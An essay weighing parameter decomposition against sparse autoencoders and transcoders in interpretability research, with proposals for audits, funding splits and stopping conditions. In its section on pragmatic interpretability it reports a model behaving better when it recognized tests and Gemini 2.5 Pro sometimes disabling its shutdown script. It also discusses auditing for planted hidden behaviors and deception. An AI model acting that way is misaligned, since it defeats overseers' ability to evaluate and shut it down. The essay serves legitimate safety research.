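In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and he recommends accepting the theory that has solved the most important problems, after allowing for its anomalies and conceptual difficulties. Pursuing a theory means working on it, and for this he gives more weight to how fast the theory is progressing. Galileo's physics at first solved fewer problems than Aristotle's, but it was still reasonable to pursue.

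VPD's scores on Gemma and Qwen are a good reason not to use the published version on models of that size. They are a weaker reason not to develop it, because the approach went from toy models to a complete small language model in about 15 months. But progress is easy to show when a research program starts from almost nothing, so the next 15 months will be more informative.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept SAEs as a tool but gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They had similar doubts about transcoders. They said they might return to this research if a particularly important and tractable direction emerged, or if there was significant progress on the core problems.

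### Finding a neutral test

Laudan's rule requires people to agree on which problems matter, and researchers in the two programs don't. VPD trains for robustness to ablation and standard transcoders train for local reconstruction, so each side tends to judge explanations by its own training target. A neutral test should use a score that neither method trains on, directly or nearly so, and should not require translating one method's parts into the other's terms.

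| Test | Which side it favors |
|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding a layer's output | Standard transcoders, ASPD and SWD, which train on a local error of this kind |
| Damage from removing unneeded parts in any combination | VPD, which trains on it |
| Next-token loss with only the active parts | VPD over standard transcoders, but not over transcoders trained on final predictions |
| Precision of edits, measured with SAE latents | ASPD, whose encoder closely resembles the SAE |
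| Intruder detection | Neither in training, but it can reward the narrow parts that splitting produces |
| Recovery of a program compiled into a network | Neither, if outsiders choose the program |
| Finding a planted behavior | Neither, if the auditor can read both tools' output equally well |

A test that favors a method is still useful when the method fails it. VPD is trained to withstand attacks, so the damage that long attacks do to it counts heavily against the current version. A transcoder's failure on the same test would be less surprising. It therefore makes sense to require each program to pass its own test first, then compare the programs on the last two tests in the table.

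But a neutral test isn't necessarily relevant. An audit can be fair to both sides and still show little about whether a method found the model's own mechanisms. Someone who wants explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the model needs removable parts, so a test for them is relevant even though only one side trains for them.

### Whether useful tasks should decide

Smith and colleagues give a good argument for judging SAEs by their performance on tasks. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE against them directly. But if SAEs will ever help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some previously difficult task possible. The team therefore compared SAEs with a strong baseline at recognizing harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, a task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability.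 The SAEs did worse. The team changed direction partly because of this result, and partly because other groups had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and there were few clear successes.

Tasks also give technical scores a meaning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by reconstruction and sparsity. The team could show that the error had fallen, but not what a lower error allowed anyone to do. Likewise, nobody knows what a researcher could do with VPD at an adversarial divergence of 0.4 that is impossible at 0.83.

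The main danger is that researchers will optimize for the task instead of the goal behind it. The DeepMind team's own example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability methods compete with black-box methods that don't have their overhead, so only work that beats the baseline continues, whether or not it produced any understanding.

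Some tasks avoid most of this conflict because they test understanding directly. A researcher can use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then run the intervention to check. The DeepMind team accepts such predictions as tasks. Swapping the numpy and pandas completions is an example, although a funder might reasonably ask for a harder test.

The choice of tool for a useful task should therefore depend on how well each tool performs that task. These results should count for less in deciding whether to develop a young method, and for more as its developers have time to tune it.

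### The pragmatic position

Pragmatic researchers start with a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. Nanda (2025) argues for this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than the simple steering vector.

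In another example, the DeepMind team didn't need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team is also wary of tiny language models, including GPT-2 small, because findings from them may not hold for the most capable models. Work on them needs an especially convincing link to a safety goal. By this standard, most of the positive evidence for VPD currently counts for little.

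Researchers with ambitious goals for interpretability can reply that these successes depend on conditions that may not last. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only while that reasoning is legible and reflects what the model does. An intervention can also succeed without anyone knowing why. The DeepMind team acknowledges that its vector for test awareness might have contained concepts related to misalignment, and so caused some of the bad behavior instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but a faithful account of what the vector did could settle the question.

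### The ambitious position

Ambitious researchers want to reverse engineer the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a full explanation to be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. VPD doesn't provide one yet, because nobody can compute the model's output from a VPD attribution graph without also running the model. On this view, a faithful decomposition is worth having even before it has a practical use, because the later steps in reverse engineering depend on it.

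Leo Gao defends the general goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also expects such understanding to last longer, since someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working. He argues that progress is measurable, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

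A commenter under Gao's post gives the most serious reply, arguing that models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in it that might change the answer. If ambitious researchers settle for good but uncertain answers, their goal becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

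The reply is especially awkward for parameter decomposition because Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs. Without a threshold, researchers can treat any failure as a reason for another round of improvements.

In practice, the two camps disagree mostly about how much of the field's effort should go to each approach. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed, and doesn't want it to stop. But the team thinks the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose a pragmatic one.

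### Auditing an 8-billion-parameter model next month

Suppose a small team has four weeks to look for hidden behavior in a fine-tuned chat model with 8 billion parameters. The team should choose its tools mainly on the evidence from audits of other models, then on cost and availability. Tests on toy circuits and adversarial ablations hardly matter here, because no parameter decomposition of the whole model exists and the team has no time to develop one.

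The team should spend the first week on the black-box methods that did best in AuditBench, which paired a helper model with simple techniques such as prefilling. If the team has the model from before fine-tuning, it should also compare that model's weights with the fine-tuned model's. This takes little compute and may expose a trigger that none of the team's prompts contain.

An SAE is worth trying if someone has already trained one for this model or its base model. Smith and colleagues recommend starting with an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. It is most useful for suggesting hypotheses that the team then checks by other means. Training a new SAE from scratch would be a poor use of the month, and so would running ASPD, because researchers have applied it to only one matrix in a model of this size. A hybrid would make sense later, if the team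 found a suspicious behavior and wanted to know which weights produced it.

The team can test its tools by planting known behaviors in ten copies of the model. Ten copies are too few to rank the tools, since six successes against four could easily be chance. But a tool that succeeds 35 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of failing on all ten, so the team should drop any tool that finds nothing.

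Finding nothing in the real model would be modest reassurance. If the team thought there was a 20 percent chance of a hidden behavior, and its methods would find one 58 percent of the time, like the best black-box method in AuditBench, an unsuccessful search should lower its estimate to

0.20 × 0.42 / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. This assumes that the AuditBench rate also applies to a smaller model.

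### Dividing three years of money

A funder planning over three years can pay for evidence before committing most of the money. Suppose parameter decomposition would receive $1 million a year and has a one-in-four chance of passing a test at the end of the first year. Committing to all three years costs $3 million. Continuing only after a pass costs $1 million + 0.25 × $2 million = $1.5 million on average. A badly designed test could end a good program, which is a reason to spend some of the first year's money on the tests.

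For an ambitious funder, tests on compiled circuits, adversarial ablations and how compute grows with model size should matter most in the first year, and audits should matter more by the third. One reasonable plan would spend 30 percent of the budget in the first year: 12 percent on parameter decomposition, 6 percent on activation methods and 12 percent on shared tests run by outsiders. Activation methods get less because other funders already support them, not because they have done worse. Their share should go to neglected questions, such as whether attribution graphs survive an adversarial attack. The funder would hold the remaining 70 percent until results come in.

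A pragmatic funder should reverse these priorities and put most of the money into audits, activation oracles and weight comparisons. Perhaps a tenth could go to parameter decomposition, which is unlikely to succeed but could be very useful if it does.

Splitting the money makes sense when each program could still succeed where the other fails and each share is large enough to support a working team. The VPD paper had eight authors, so a funder who can afford only three or four researchers should probably choose one program and rely on other funders to support the second.

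Funding a hybrid method requires a specific reason. A funder who wants a tool can support ASPD for its results alone. But if ASPD succeeds, it won't be obvious which program its success supports, and PD Transcoder already matches it on several measures. An ambitious funder would learn more from VPD with a local error term, because it keeps the ablation requirement and tests a definite explanation of why VPD performs poorly in deep models.

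### Results that should make backers stop

Backers and critics should agree on stopping conditions before anyone runs the tests. The numbers below are proposals, based on results that already exist.

| Deadline | Stop this parameter decomposition work if | Stop this activation dictionary work if |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | **Scaling up:** VPD's developers, with a fixed tuning budget, can't decompose all of GPT-2 small and keep the divergence after a 20-step attack below 0.83, the four-layer model's score | **Reverse engineering with dictionaries:** well-tuned transcoders miss more than half the steps of programs compiled into networks |
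| End of year 2 | **Decomposing whole large models:** runs on a 2-billion-parameter model pass the attack test, but intruder scores stay below 0.30, where guessing gives 0.20 | **New SAE designs:** two in a row improve reconstruction but don't beat simple baselines on any task outside their training |
| End of year 3 | **Auditing tools:** with 56 or more test models and no access to the originals, the gain over chat alone is below 8 percentage points | **Auditing tools:** on the same models, adding a dictionary to the best black-box method gains less than 8 points |

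The decision should include a separate condition for compute. If the tokens needed for a good decomposition grow in proportion to model size, using VPD to decompose a whole model with 8 billion parameters would take millions of GPU-hours. In that case, backers should give up on decomposing whole models of that size and keep only the targeted version of VPD.

Meeting one of these conditions ends only the work specified in it. For example, transcoders that fail on compiled programs may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses in an audit. A research program that has lost its funding could apply again, just as Prout's hypothesis was revived after the discovery of isotopes. But its backers should bring a changed method and a new prediction that has already come true.

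Individual researchers need much shorter deadlines. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a research direction shows signs of working, and recommends extending an exploration no more than once without a task to test it on. It allows longer for work with slower experiments, such as designing new architectures. For VPD, a sensible period would be one complete training run on a small model, followed by a review with someone outside the project.
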